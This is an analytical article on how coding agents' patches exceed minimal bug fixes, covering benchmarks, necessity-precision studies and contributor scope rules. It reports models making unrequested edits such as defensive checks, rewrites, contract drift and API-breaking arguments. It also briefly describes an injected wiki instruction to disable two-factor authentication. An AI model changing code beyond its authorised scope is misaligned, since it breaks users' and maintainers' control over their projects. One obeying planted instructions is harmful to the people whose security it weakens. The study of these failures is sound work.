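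The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection is partly a matter of taste. METR adjusted for this by dividing each agent's acceptance rate by 68%. After the adjustment, the agents' success rate was on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

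For each rejected patch, the maintainers chose a main reason:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't resolve the issue properly, or the solution has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch touches unrelated code and causes breakages.
- **Code quality:** the patch is verbose, for example, or doesn't follow the project's standards.

Only the "breaks other code" category specifically covers damage outside the fix, so METR's result does not mean that half of passing patches break something. A patch can fail on quality even if it behaves exactly like the developers' own. METR describes much of the progress between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as better code quality, and rates GPT-5 well below the Anthropic models on quality.

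The study may also undercount breakages. The maintainers had no continuous integration (the automated checks a project normally runs on every proposed change), so they had to spot damage by reading the code. METR also deleted leftover debugging files before the review because nobody had told the agents to remove them. This was fair to the agents, but it hid one kind of collateral change from the reviewers.

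METR draws only limited conclusions about agents' abilities from this result, because each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in its study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the agents that Wang and colleagues examined are older, so current agents may do better on both measures.

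## What counts as a minimal fix, and how far models exceed it

Developers often want a fix to be as small as possible, which can mean that it makes the fewest changes of any working patch, that it stops working if any part is removed, or that it changes the program's behaviour least. The agent's `parse_date` patch fails all three standards, but many patches meet one and fail another.

### The fewest changes

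By the strictest standard, a patch is minimal if no working patch makes fewer changes. Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, write this as

minimal fix = the set of edits E with the smallest |E| such that the edited program passes all the tests

where |E| is the number of edited lines. Nobody can try every possible patch, so this is usually impossible to establish. It is expensive even to find the smallest working part of a patch that already exists. A patch of n units has 2ⁿ subsets, so one with 20 units has more than a million, and each needs its own test run.

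A repair tool can avoid trying patches one by one if it limits the kinds of edit it considers. Mechtaev, Yi and Roychoudhury (2015), in *DirectFix*, count changed expressions, such as the comparison `x > y`, instead of lines. Their tool works like this:

1. It translates the faulty program into a logical formula relating its inputs to its outputs.
2. It adds a hard constraint for each test, which requires the right output.
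3. It adds soft constraints, which ask each expression to keep its present structure.
4. A solver then looks for a solution that satisfies every hard constraint and breaks as few soft ones as possible. The broken ones mark the expressions to edit, and the solution supplies their replacements.

DirectFix repaired 59% of 98 faulty versions of C programs, and 56% of its repairs were logically equivalent to the correct code. On a 135-line program, it took an average of 3 minutes 20 seconds, while SemFix, an earlier tool that doesn't look for simple repairs, took 9 seconds. For larger programs, the researchers had to specify which functions might be faulty.

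DirectFix makes its patches as simple as it can. On the bugs that both DirectFix and SemFix repaired, 31% of DirectFix's patches still caused a regression on a larger set of tests, compared with 54% of SemFix's. This is some evidence that smaller patches are safer, but SemFix also can't edit more than one line, so patch size may not explain the whole difference. A simple patch can also be wrong if the tests it has to pass are weak, as GenProg's deletions showed.

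### No unit left to remove

A standard that takes less work to apply comes from delta debugging, a method for shrinking an input that makes a program fail. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) applied it in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* to a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when printed. The algorithm removes chunks of the input, checks whether the program still fails, and tries smaller chunks when it can't remove any chunk without losing the failure. It reduced 896 lines of HTML to one line in 57 test runs, and a second pass reduced that line to the single tag `<SELECT>`.

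The result is 1-minimal, which means that removing any single element makes the failure disappear. The same idea applies to a patch if we replace the condition "the program still fails" with "the oracle still accepts the program". A patch is 1-minimal if the oracle rejects the program whenever a single unit of the patch is reverted, or equivalently, if the patch's necessity precision is 100%.

Checking this for a patch of n units takes n test runs. *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller's draft of the same paper, gives an upper bound of n² + 3n runs for reducing an input of n elements to a 1-minimal one. For 20 units that is at most 460 runs, which is practical with a fast test suite.

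A 1-minimal patch can still contain collateral change. Suppose the agent renames `p` to `parts` in `parse_date`, and the line that creates the variable is far enough from the line that uses it that the two edits count as separate units. Reverting either unit alone crashes the function, so both look necessary, even though reverting them together would do no harm. If the agent instead rewrites a whole function as one contiguous block, the patch has a single unit. Reverting that unit brings the bug back, so the patch is 1-minimal however much it changes.

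As with the type guard, what counts as minimal depends on how strict the oracle is. Zeller fed random characters to flex, a tool that generates text scanners. The method reduced the input to 2,121 characters when any crash counted as a failure, but only to 6,749 when flex had to crash in the same place as before.

### The smallest change in behaviour

Two patches of equal size can affect a program very differently. D'Antoni, Samanta and Singh, in *Qlose*, give an example much like this one, in which a function should report whether the character `c` appears in the text `s` at any position up to `k`:

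```python
def contains(s, c, k):
    for j in range(k):       # fault: should be range(k + 1)
        if s[j] == c:
            return True
    return False
```

All three tests happen to search for a question mark. One possible fix corrects the loop to also check position `k`. Another replaces `s[j] == c` with `c == '?'`, which makes the function answer "yes" whenever it searches for a question mark. Both fixes change one expression and pass all the tests, so counting edits can't distinguish them.

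D'Antoni and colleagues therefore run the old and new programs on the tests that both pass and compare the executions step by step. When searching `aba?gc`, the faulty program takes ten steps. The good fix takes the same ten, so its distance from the original is 0. The bad fix stops after four steps, two of which differ from the original, so its distance is six missing steps plus two different ones, or 8.

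This standard comes closest to what a cautious maintainer wants, but it is the hardest to establish. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave alike on every input, so the researchers measure distance only on the available tests and miss any change those tests don't exercise. The measure can also penalise harmless changes, such as a faster method that reaches the same answers by different steps.

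A patch could also preserve behaviour while rewriting most of the code, so the researchers combine this distance with a count of the edits. Their tool, which they evaluated on 11 student programs, only replaces existing expressions. It couldn't produce even the developers' fix for `parse_date`, which adds a statement.

### Measuring the excess

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by creating the bugs themselves. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) took 400 correct Python functions from BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks with tests, and put one or two small faults into each. A fault might turn `<` into `<=`, shift a list index by one or reverse a sort order. They kept a function only if its tests then failed.

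The reference repair, called the gold repair, undoes the faults. Half of the gold repairs change a single token (a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and none affects more than two lines. This is a far better standard for a minimal fix than real bugs usually offer, though undoing a fault isn't always the smallest fix. In a related set of tasks used for training experiments, 8.5% of the correct repairs changed fewer tokens than the reference.

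The main measure is the excess edit distance:

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Here C is the corrupted function, G the gold repair and M the model's version. The distance d between two functions is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, divided by the token count of the longer function. Comments and formatting don't count.

Suppose the corrupted function body is `return age > 18` and the correct one is `return age >= 18`. Each has four tokens and one of them differs, so d(G, C) = 1/4 = 0.25. Now suppose the model writes this instead:

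```python
if age is None:
    return False
return age >= 18
```

This version has 11 tokens. Turning the corrupted version into it takes seven insertions and one replacement, so d(M, C) = 8/11 ≈ 0.73 and the excess is about 0.48. The benchmark's functions average 110 tokens, so one extra check adds much less to the excess there.

In real cases, a model's edit can exceed the minimal fix by far more than this. One function needed a one-line correction to an off-by-one error, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation, type conversion, missing-value handling and code to resample a curve. GPT-5.4's version passes all five of the task's tests, and Zhu and colleagues confirmed that the one-line fix does too. They gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models whose five answers all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to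 60.

Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average excess was 0.195. The table gives some of the results for prompts that simply asked for a fix. The excess figures cover only repairs that passed the tests.

| Model | Tasks passed, little or no reasoning | Excess, little or no reasoning | Excess, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
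| Grok 4.3 | 87.8% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.0% | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 73.8% | 0.40 | 0.44 |

If GPT-5.4 with reasoning had only added code, an excess of 0.39 would mean that about 40% of the tokens in a typical finished function were new.

Zhu and colleagues stress that a model can pass many tests and still over-edit, and GPT-5.5 is a fair example. But in this table, the models that over-edit heavily also fail more tasks. Perhaps extra code gives a model more chances to break a function that was nearly right. Or a model that understands the function well may have less reason to rewrite it. The table doesn't show which explanation is right.

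Reasoning had no consistent effect on the excess, raising it for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 and lowering it slightly for several other models. It can also change the kind of code a model adds. With reasoning, GPT-5.5's excess stayed the same, but its repairs added more cognitive complexity, a measure that rises with branches and nesting.

Larger models don't reliably make fewer unnecessary changes either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, bigger versions generally fixed more functions, but the excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter version to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Newer OpenAI models did improve, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. All the models here are older than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1, which Cuadron and Gupta tested, so the ranking may no longer hold.

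The request ended with "Fix and complete my function", which may have inflated the figures, because a model could reasonably take "complete" as an invitation to add things. When the researchers added an instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell to 0.131.

### Does a high excess mean unnecessary edits?

To check that the measure matches what developers see, Zhu and colleagues showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of passing repairs without naming the models. For each pair, the developers chose which repair was easier to review and which was more faithful to the original. Where a majority had a preference, it favoured the repair with the lower excess in 94.8% of cases for ease of review and 96.9% for faithfulness. The developers knew the researchers, but that is unlikely to explain such close agreement.

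A low excess is therefore a good sign, but a high excess doesn't prove that a repair contains unnecessary edits. In a separate check, one annotator read 100 passing repairs with high excess and found unnecessary edits in 79 of them. Another 17 were valid alternative fixes that differed from the reference, and four were unclear. About one in six of the clear cases was a false alarm. That error rate is tolerable when comparing averages, but it would make the score a poor reason to reject a particular patch.

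The researchers also sorted the extra code by type. GPT-5.5 labelled 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, and a repair could have several labels:

- **Defensive checks (64.2%):** the model adds validation or fallbacks for inputs that may never occur. The type guard in `parse_date` is a small example.
- **Data-flow rewrites (63.2%):** the model solves the task again in its own way. In one case, DeepSeek V3.2 replaced a simple count of fruit with its own dictionaries and loops, when only two conditions needed correcting.
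- **Contract drift (34.7%):** the model changes what the function returns or does to the world outside it. GPT-5.5 repaired a function that logs processor use, but made it write a single JSON list instead of one record per line.
- **New features (23.6%):** the model adds things like plots or extra reporting.
- **Backup resources (3.2%):** the model adds hard-coded data in case something is missing.

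Contract drift matters most for anyone worried about regressions, because it would break a program that reads the processor log line by line. When five models repeated the exercise on a sample, they agreed least on this label, so its share is the least certain.

These percentages describe only the 530 extreme repairs, which were 6% of the 8,195 passing repairs from the five models whose output the researchers labelled. About a third of the passing repairs were no larger than the reference, and half had an excess of 0.1 or less. GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the extreme repairs. Without those 213, the share with defensive checks drops to 53% and the share with data-flow rewrites rises to about 70%, so models seem to over-edit in different ways.

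### Precision and recall

Excess distance gives one number for a whole repair. The Precise Debugging Benchmark instead looks at each bug in a program separately. Zhu, Chai and colleagues had language models insert faults into correct Python programs and combined up to four one-line faults in the same program, at least three lines apart. They then scored each repair on two measures:

precision = edited lines that the successful fixes needed ÷ all lines the model edited

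recall = bugs fixed ÷ bugs inserted

To score one bug, the benchmark starts with a program in which all the other bugs have their reference fixes. It applies only the model's edits near the remaining bug and runs the tests. If they pass, it searches for the smallest part of those edits that still passes. A model that changes ten lines to fix two one-line bugs therefore gets 100% recall but only 20% precision. A correct fix that needs a line or two more than the reference still gets full credit.

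The researchers told the models to make minimal edits, so the main results don't show how the models behave by default. Even so, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76.1% of the programs with a precision of 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking passed on 79.0% with a precision of 45.0%. More than half of the lines they edited didn't count towards a fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed about as often, with precision above 71%. When the researchers removed the instruction on a smaller sample, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision fell below 20% and Gemini's fell by 40 percentage points.

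Precision in the main result is lower than it would be on an ordinary mix of these bugs, because the researchers removed 1,840 easy programs that at least seven of the nine models had repaired perfectly. On the full set, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision was 50.3% and DeepSeek's was 56.0%, and the gap between models remained.

The researchers read a sample of repairs that passed the tests with imperfect precision or recall, and found that 66.8% of the imprecise edits changed code that was already correct. Another 13.7% were correct but larger than necessary, and 1.9% fixed real bugs that the reference solution had missed. The benchmark penalises these fixes too. Redundant checks made up only 9.8%, far below the share of defensive checks that Zhu, Lim and Kan found, but the figures aren't directly comparable because one study told its models to edit minimally and the other labelled only the most extreme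 repairs.

Recall has a similar weakness. About one in six of the passing repairs had a recall below 100%. Most of these repairs were correct, but the model had restructured the program so heavily that the benchmark couldn't match its edits to the bugs.

Both studies use artificial faults and short programs. The functions in Zhu, Lim and Kan's benchmark average about ten lines of executable code, and a model that has to print a corrected function in full may rewrite more of it than an agent that edits a few lines of a large file. But agents also make unnecessary changes. When Zhu, Chai and colleagues tested Claude Code on a sample of their programs, with access to the tests and error messages, its precision was only about 50%. Letting other models revise their repairs up to three times helped them pass more tests, but in most cases their precision stayed the same or fell.

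## Which parts of a repository patch are needed

The minimal fix for a bug in a real repository is rarely known, so researchers have mostly compared agents' patches with the developers' patches for the same bugs. The simplest comparison is of patch size.

### How much larger agents' patches are

In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) collected patches by 28 repair systems from the November 2025 leaderboard for the 500-task version of SWE-bench. For each task a system resolved, they divided the number of lines its patch added or deleted by the number in the developer patch, then averaged these ratios for each system. All 28 averages were above 1, and the median system changed 2.22 times as many lines as the developers. Compared with the developer patches, the median system also edited 13% more files and had 44% higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent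 paths through the code.

The averages ranged from 18% above the developers for Agentless, which follows a fixed series of steps, to 15,143% above for a system from Zai. Tests and scripts explain much of the top of this range. The researchers found edits to tests or to scripts that reproduce the bug in 320 of Zai's 341 successful patches. The four systems that exceeded the developers by more than 1,000% also had the largest shares of such patches. SWE-bench keeps the developers' tests in a separate test patch, so an agent that adds a regression test appears to have written more than a developer who added the same test.

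Tests don't explain the median, though. The median system had such edits in only seven of its successful patches, and Trae and Lingxi, which had none, still exceeded the developers by 98% and 82%. The averaging method may account for some of the excess. Suppose an agent changes 10 lines where the developers changed 2, and 80 lines where they changed 100. The average ratio is 2.9, or 190% above the developers, although the agent changed fewer lines in total (90 against 102). Half of the developer patches in this benchmark change seven lines or fewer, so a few added lines can produce a large ratio.

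Luo and colleagues, who also trained a model to shorten finished patches, examined which features of the systems are associated with larger patches. Systems that repeatedly revise a candidate patch produced patches that were on average 406% larger than the developers' patches, compared with 96% for the other systems. The excess was 223% for the 12 systems with the highest resolve rates and 118% for the 12 with the lowest. It was similar for systems that ask the model for a minimal patch (209%) and those that give no instruction about size (191%). The researchers present these as associations because the systems also differ in their models and in many other ways.

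In ordinary projects, the size gap between agents' and people's pull requests depends on the sample. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) reports a median of 90 changed lines across 31,268 pull requests by agents and 88 across 6,135 by people. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that agents added a median of 48 lines and people 24, and that 40% of the agents' pull requests had several purposes, compared with 12% of the people's. Neither study had agents and people do the same tasks, and only about a quarter of Pham and Ghaleb's pull requests were bug fixes.

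Developers' bug-fixing commits also contain many changes that don't fix the bug. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, had four people label each changed line in 3,498 commits to Java projects. Only 25% of the lines helped to fix the bug, while 40% changed tests and 14% changed documentation. Even in production code, which excludes tests, 75% of the changed lines in the median commit helped to fix the bug. A patch four times as long as the bare fix can therefore be ordinary work.

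### Reverting one unit at a time

Goel and colleagues avoid relying on size by testing each part of a patch separately. Their method, Delta Residue Attribution, starts from the recorded run of an agent that resolved its task:

1. **Replay the run.** Apply the agent's edits to the original files in order, noting which step last wrote or deleted each line. Discard the run if the result differs from the submitted patch, as it did in about 3% of the SWE-bench runs.
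2. **Split the patch into units.** Sort them into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and edits to comments or formatting.
3. **Trace each unit to a step.** Find the last step that touched the unit, then use simple rules and a language model to label the step's purpose, such as reproducing the bug, trying out an idea, writing the fix or revising it.
4. **Revert each unit in turn.** Leave the rest of the patch in place and run the task tests. If they fail, the unit is needed. Restore it before reverting the next one.

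For a patch with k units, the score is

necessity precision = (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ) ÷ k

where nᵢ is 1 if the oracle rejects the patch without unit i, and 0 if it still accepts it. For the `parse_date` patch, where the tests need only the fix, this gives (0 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1/4.

The main results cover only code units. SWE-bench resets the test files before grading, so reverting a test the agent wrote can't change the outcome. The researchers also graded the developer patches the same way to get a baseline.

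They applied the method to 7,660 successful patches that 18 models wrote in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Of these, 6,728 are for the 500-task version of SWE-bench. The other 932 are for DeepSWE, a benchmark whose 113 tasks are longer, span five programming languages, and ask for new features.

### Mostly tests, and some surplus code

On SWE-bench, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, close to Luo and colleagues' figure. But 82% of the patches edited a test file, and the ratio falls to 1.09 without test files. For code alone it is 0.86, so the median model changed fewer lines of code than the developers did.

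The two studies agree on the total length of the agents' patches but not on what the patches contain. Most of the systems that Luo and colleagues examined rarely added tests, and the study's averages give a lot of weight to tasks with tiny developer patches. Goel and colleagues' agents used newer models that wrote many tests, and that study's code ratio divides the agents' total lines by the developers' total lines. A patch twice as long as the developers' can therefore be either a sprawling fix or a compact one with good tests.

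Goel and colleagues call an edit "extra" if it changes tests or if the task tests still pass without it. On SWE-bench, 61% of the extra edits were to tests, 21% to code, 13% to documentation and 5% to comments or formatting. On DeepSWE, 58% were to code and 26% to tests.

Many of the added tests were useful. The researchers put 1,962 small artificial bugs into patched code from 271 tasks. The agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the task tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the task tests missed. A maintainer might welcome such tests even though nobody asked for them, so counting them as damage would be misleading.

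On SWE-bench, the agents' code had an average necessity precision of 0.887, compared with 0.864 for the developers' code. This means that, on average, 11% of the code units in an agent's patch weren't needed to pass the task tests. On DeepSWE, the averages were 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers.

The 11% figure understates how much of a typical multi-part patch is unneeded, because about 56% of the agents' SWE-bench patches have only one code unit and automatically score 1. Among patches with at least two code units, the average score is about 0.75 for agents and 0.73 for developers. If we pool all the code units instead of averaging over patches, about 26% of the agents' units and 33% of the developers' are unneeded. A reviewer can therefore expect the tests to pass without about a quarter of the code units in an agent's multi-unit patch.

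### Where the unneeded code comes from

Before the study, Goel and colleagues predicted that at least 40% of the unneeded units would be leftovers from debugging. Among unneeded code units, only 4% (154 of 3,987) were. Steps that wrote the fix produced 83% of the unneeded code, and steps that revised it produced another 11%.

The `parse_date` run is unusual because its type guard and debug log are left over from earlier experiments. More often, an agent would add something like the guard in the same edit as the check for empty text. A harness could delete forgotten debug lines fairly easily, but if the model added the extra code as part of the fix, keeping it out of the final patch requires a different model or pruning afterwards.

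Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *TRIM*. They argue that agents accumulate abandoned attempts while searching for a fix and have no reason to remove them once the tests pass. In one of their examples, an agent repairing a memory leak in the Linux kernel changed 21 lines over three rounds of editing and testing. Only three of those lines, all from the last round, were needed.

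Part of the disagreement probably comes from labels. Goel and colleagues' method would likely class a failed attempt at a fix as a "fix" step rather than as debugging, but failed attempts are unlikely to explain most of the excess in their runs. Only about a tenth of the code units came from revisions, which suggests that most fixes took one attempt. Kernel bugs may take more attempts than typical SWE-bench tasks. The step labels also contain some error, because a language model assigned most of them and no person checked them. In a sample of steps, a second model agreed 89% of the time on whether a step was debugging.

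### Differences between models

Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers did on SWE-bench, and four showed no clear difference. The other three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more. The table gives a selection.

| Author of the patch | SWE-bench tasks resolved | Necessity precision, SWE-bench | DeepSWE tasks resolved | Necessity precision, DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
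| Developers | – | 0.864 | – | 0.785 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89.4% | 0.900 | 67.3% | 0.790 |
| Kimi K3 | 88.4% | 0.897 | 66.4% | 0.822 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 0.912 | 49.6% | 0.866 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 84.4% | 0.889 | 67.3% | 0.749 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 0.765 | 65.5% | 0.748 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.4% | 0.789 | 68.1% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.6% | 0.922 | 41.6% | 0.814 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.4% | 0.887 | 68.1% | 0.767 |
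| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0% | 0.946 | 21.2% | 0.798 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash resolved almost the same share of SWE-bench tasks, but Gemini's patches had 1.23 unneeded code units per task, compared with 0.34 for Sonnet's. The gap between the Gemini Flash models and the developers remained when the researchers compared models on the same tasks and when they gave longer units more weight.

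The harness seems to matter much less than the model. When some of the same models wrote patches in Claude Code and other agents instead of Copilot CLI, the scores differed by less than 0.02. Cuadron and Gupta found a larger effect for regressions, where changing the harness sometimes doubled the share of affected chains.

OpenAI's models over-edited heavily in Zhu, Lim and Kan's tests on single functions, but here they mostly did at least as well as the developers. The models here are newer and didn't have to print whole functions, either of which may explain the change.

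On SWE-bench, a model's necessity precision had no clear relation to its resolve rate. The rank correlation was −0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 means exactly opposite rankings. On DeepSWE it was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. It was still −0.52 after the researchers adjusted for which tasks each model had solved. Perhaps code that handles cases nobody mentioned sometimes passes a hidden test by luck. But DeepSWE's tasks are feature requests, so the SWE-bench result is the better guide to bug fixing, and it gives no reason to expect models with higher resolve rates to write tidier or messier fixes.

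### Probing behaviour that the tests miss

The developer baseline shows a weakness in this oracle. The task tests pass without 33% of the developers' own code units, but it's unlikely that a third of the code in these merged fixes was pointless. Often the tests don't check what that code does. On SWE-bench Pro, where developer patches are much larger, the developers' average necessity precision was only about 0.5.

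Goel and colleagues therefore examined the unneeded code units with behavioural probes modelled on Wang and colleagues' PatchDiff. For each unit, they gave GPT-6.1 Sol the issue and the lines that would be reverted, but not the task tests or the developer patch. The model wrote short scripts that call the affected code and print the results. They ran the scripts on three versions of the program: one with the agent's full patch, one with that patch minus the unit, and one with the developer patch.

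A probe for the type guard might call `parse_date(20261205)`. The agent's full patch returns `None`, but the developer patch and the agent's patch without the guard both raise an error, so the guard changes behaviour that the developers left alone. If the developers' fix had also returned `None` for numbers, the guard would have matched behaviour that the developers chose but no test covers. Renaming the variable doesn't change the output on any probe, so the rename is inert.

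The researchers probed 3,559 of the agents' unneeded code units, with these results:

| How the developer patch behaves | What this suggests about the unit | Share of units |
|---|---|---|
| Like the agent's patch without the unit | It makes a change that the developers didn't make | 44.6% |
| Like the agent's full patch | It matches untested behaviour of the developers' fix | 35.5% |
| The same as both, on every probe | It is inert | 11.5% |
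| Like neither | It changes behaviour in some other way | 4.7% |
| Differently from probe to probe | Unclear | 3.7% |

About 89% of these units changed the program's behaviour, so a reviewer can't assume that code is harmless because it isn't needed to pass the tests. But over a third did something that the developers' fix also does, so removing those could make the fix worse.

The probes seem fairly reliable at detecting a change. The researchers tried them on 112 agent units that the task tests need, and the probes detected a difference for every one. Judgements about less obvious changes vary more. Two models assessed 388 unneeded units. GPT-6.1 Sol found a change in behaviour for 89% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 for 81%.

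### Why a stronger oracle reverses the comparison

The researchers used the probes to build a strengthened oracle, which counts a unit as needed if the task tests fail without it or if it makes the same behavioural change as the developer patch. They also tried a looser standard, which counts a unit as needed if it changes behaviour at all.

| A code unit is needed if… | Agents | Developers | Agents' lead, in percentage points |
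|---|---|---|---|
| the task tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
| the tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour as the developer patch does | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
| the tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour at all | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

With the strengthened oracle, the agents go from 2.3 points ahead of the developers to 4.5 points behind. Twelve of the 18 models fall significantly below the developers, and none remain above them.

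Some of this reversal is built into the standard. Any developer unit that changes behaviour automatically matches the developer patch, so it counts as needed. The strengthened oracle therefore reclassified as needed 84% of the developers' unneeded units that the researchers probed, but only 35% of the agents'. An agent gets no credit for handling an unusual input sensibly if the developer patch handles it differently. The loosest standard treats developers and agents alike, but it would count the type guard as needed, along with any unit that breaks something.

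I don't think any of the three gaps settles whether agents over-edit more than developers when they fix bugs. The count of unrequested changes is more informative. The 1,586 units in the first row of the probe table are about 10% of the code units the agents wrote, or roughly one for every four patches. Wang and colleagues found that the issue often doesn't specify which behaviour the user wanted, so not all of these units are mistakes.

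### No human labels yet

Goel and colleagues checked whether the units that this method flags as "unneeded" lie outside every function that the developers edited. This check is a substitute for asking reviewers whether they would remove the flagged units, which nobody has yet done. When one agent unit from outside those functions is compared with one from inside, the "unneeded" label ranks the outside unit higher about 72% of the time, counting ties as half. Ranking by size does so only 48% of the time, which is no better than chance. However, 57% of the flagged units were inside functions that the developers had also changed.

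The researchers have prepared 80 units for people to label. Two language models have already labeled them and agreed on 72, but both are among the 18 models in the study. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) provides the closest human evidence, but its maintainers accepted or rejected whole patches, so a rejection for wordy code doesn't show which lines the maintainer would have cut.

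People who label units by hand will also disagree about some of them. In Herbold and colleagues' study, consensus on a line required at least three of the four labellers to agree, and they did not reach it for 14% of the changed lines in production code. Most of those disagreements were about whether the line was part of the bug fix.

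## What a bug report authorises the agent to change

Tests can show that a patch needs an edit but not that anyone authorised it, and some edits pass one of these checks and fail the other:

| | Within scope | Outside scope |
|---|---|---|
| The patch needs it | The check for empty text in `parse_date` | A new compulsory argument for a public function |
| The patch doesn't need it | A regression test for `parse_date("")` | The debug log |

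The patch doesn't need a regression test from the agent to pass the task tests, but many projects expect one. SwitchDin, which has adapted Google's advice on code changes for its own developers, wants related test code in every pull request. In a project with a rule like that, a request to fix a bug includes adding a test for the fix.

The compulsory argument is a harder case. `parse_date` adds 2000 to any two-digit year, so a customer born in March 1985 who types `85-03-14` gets a birth date in 2085. Suppose a user reports this, and the agent gives `parse_date` a required second argument that states whether the date is in the past or the future. It updates every call in the project and the tests pass. Reverting the argument brings the bug back, so the patch needs it. But if other projects call `parse_date` with one argument, those calls will now crash, and a report about one wrong birth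 date hardly authorises that.

The patch needs the argument only because of how the agent chose to fix the bug. The agent could have left `parse_date` alone and made the form subtract 100 years from any future birth date. When a fix seems to need something nobody has authorised, the agent should first look for another fix.

The person who writes a bug report often isn't the person who can authorise changes. Anyone can file an issue on most public GitHub projects, and the developer who hands it to an agent may not have read it closely. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, describes a similar case. A user asks the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to include an instruction to disable two-factor authentication. OpenAI wants the model to stop and check with the user. If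 someone proposes in an issue to fix a connection error by disabling certificate checks, an agent should treat that as a stranger's suggestion.

### Rules for human contributors

Software projects had rules about unrelated edits long before coding agents existed. The rule for contributors in the Linux kernel documentation is "Solve only one problem per patch." A contributor who fixes a bug in a driver and also makes the driver faster has to submit two patches, but a single change to many files goes in one patch. According to the documentation, the rule exists so that reviewers can understand and verify each patch, and so that each patch is justifiable on its own merits.

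The Linux kernel documentation's *Posting patches* allows a fairly large patch if it contains one logical change. It also warns against splitting changes too finely, citing someone who posted the edits to a single file as 500 patches. Each patch must leave a kernel that builds and runs, because developers test the intermediate versions when looking for the source of a regression.

The kernel's stable releases, which bring selected fixes to people who already run a given version, have stricter rules. Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Everything you ever wanted to know about Linux -stable releases*, a fix must:

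- already exist in the main version of Linux, in the same or an equivalent form
- be obviously correct and tested
- take up no more than 100 lines, including the unchanged lines that `diff` prints around each edit
- fix a real bug that bothers people, unless it only adds a device ID
- follow the general rules on submitting patches.

An older version of the Linux kernel documentation also required a patch to "fix only one thing" and ruled out fixes for hypothetical problems. The agent's `parse_date` patch is 18 lines long with context, so it would easily meet the length limit, but it would break the rule against fixing more than one thing because the new variable name and the debug log have nothing to do with empty text.

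Google gives its developers softer limits. *Small CLs* says a CL (changelist, Google's name for a proposed change) should be one self-contained change. About 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too many, and reviewers may reject a change for its size alone. Google also advises developers to keep most refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, out of bug fixes. But a focused change can still be large. A Google handout on testing points out that a new argument type in a public method may require edits to dozens of files at once.

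Some developers set stricter limits. Mercurial's developers, who make a version-control tool, count a bug fix plus an unrelated typo correction as two changes. In *Structure & Behavior PRs*, Beck wants each pull request to change either the code's structure or its behaviour, never both. That rule would keep even a clearer variable name out of the `parse_date` fix.

All these rules are about how changes are grouped for submission. A kernel contributor who notices a second bug can fix it in a separate patch, and a maintainer then decides whether to accept it.

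### Rules for models

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec requires a "scope of autonomy" that the user and the model both understand. The scope sets which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the model has to stop and ask. The model needs the approval of the user or developer for anything outside it. "No exceptions apply", even when the extra action seems to be good for the user. An unrequested second patch could therefore break this rule even if a kernel maintainer would be glad to have it.

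A product's design can set the scope without discussion. In OpenAI's example, a user has switched on automatic edits in a coding app and asks for a fix to a memory leak in an image-processing function. The model adds the missing call that frees a temporary image and tells the user what it changed. For longer jobs, OpenAI suggests a written record with fields for the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest finishing time. The platform can enforce these limits.

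The 2025 rules allow some inference. OpenAI wants models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and to recognise that a user who pastes in code and a failing test probably wants a fix. It also warns against a scope so narrow that the user has to confirm every trivial step, because people who see too many approval requests start to approve them all.

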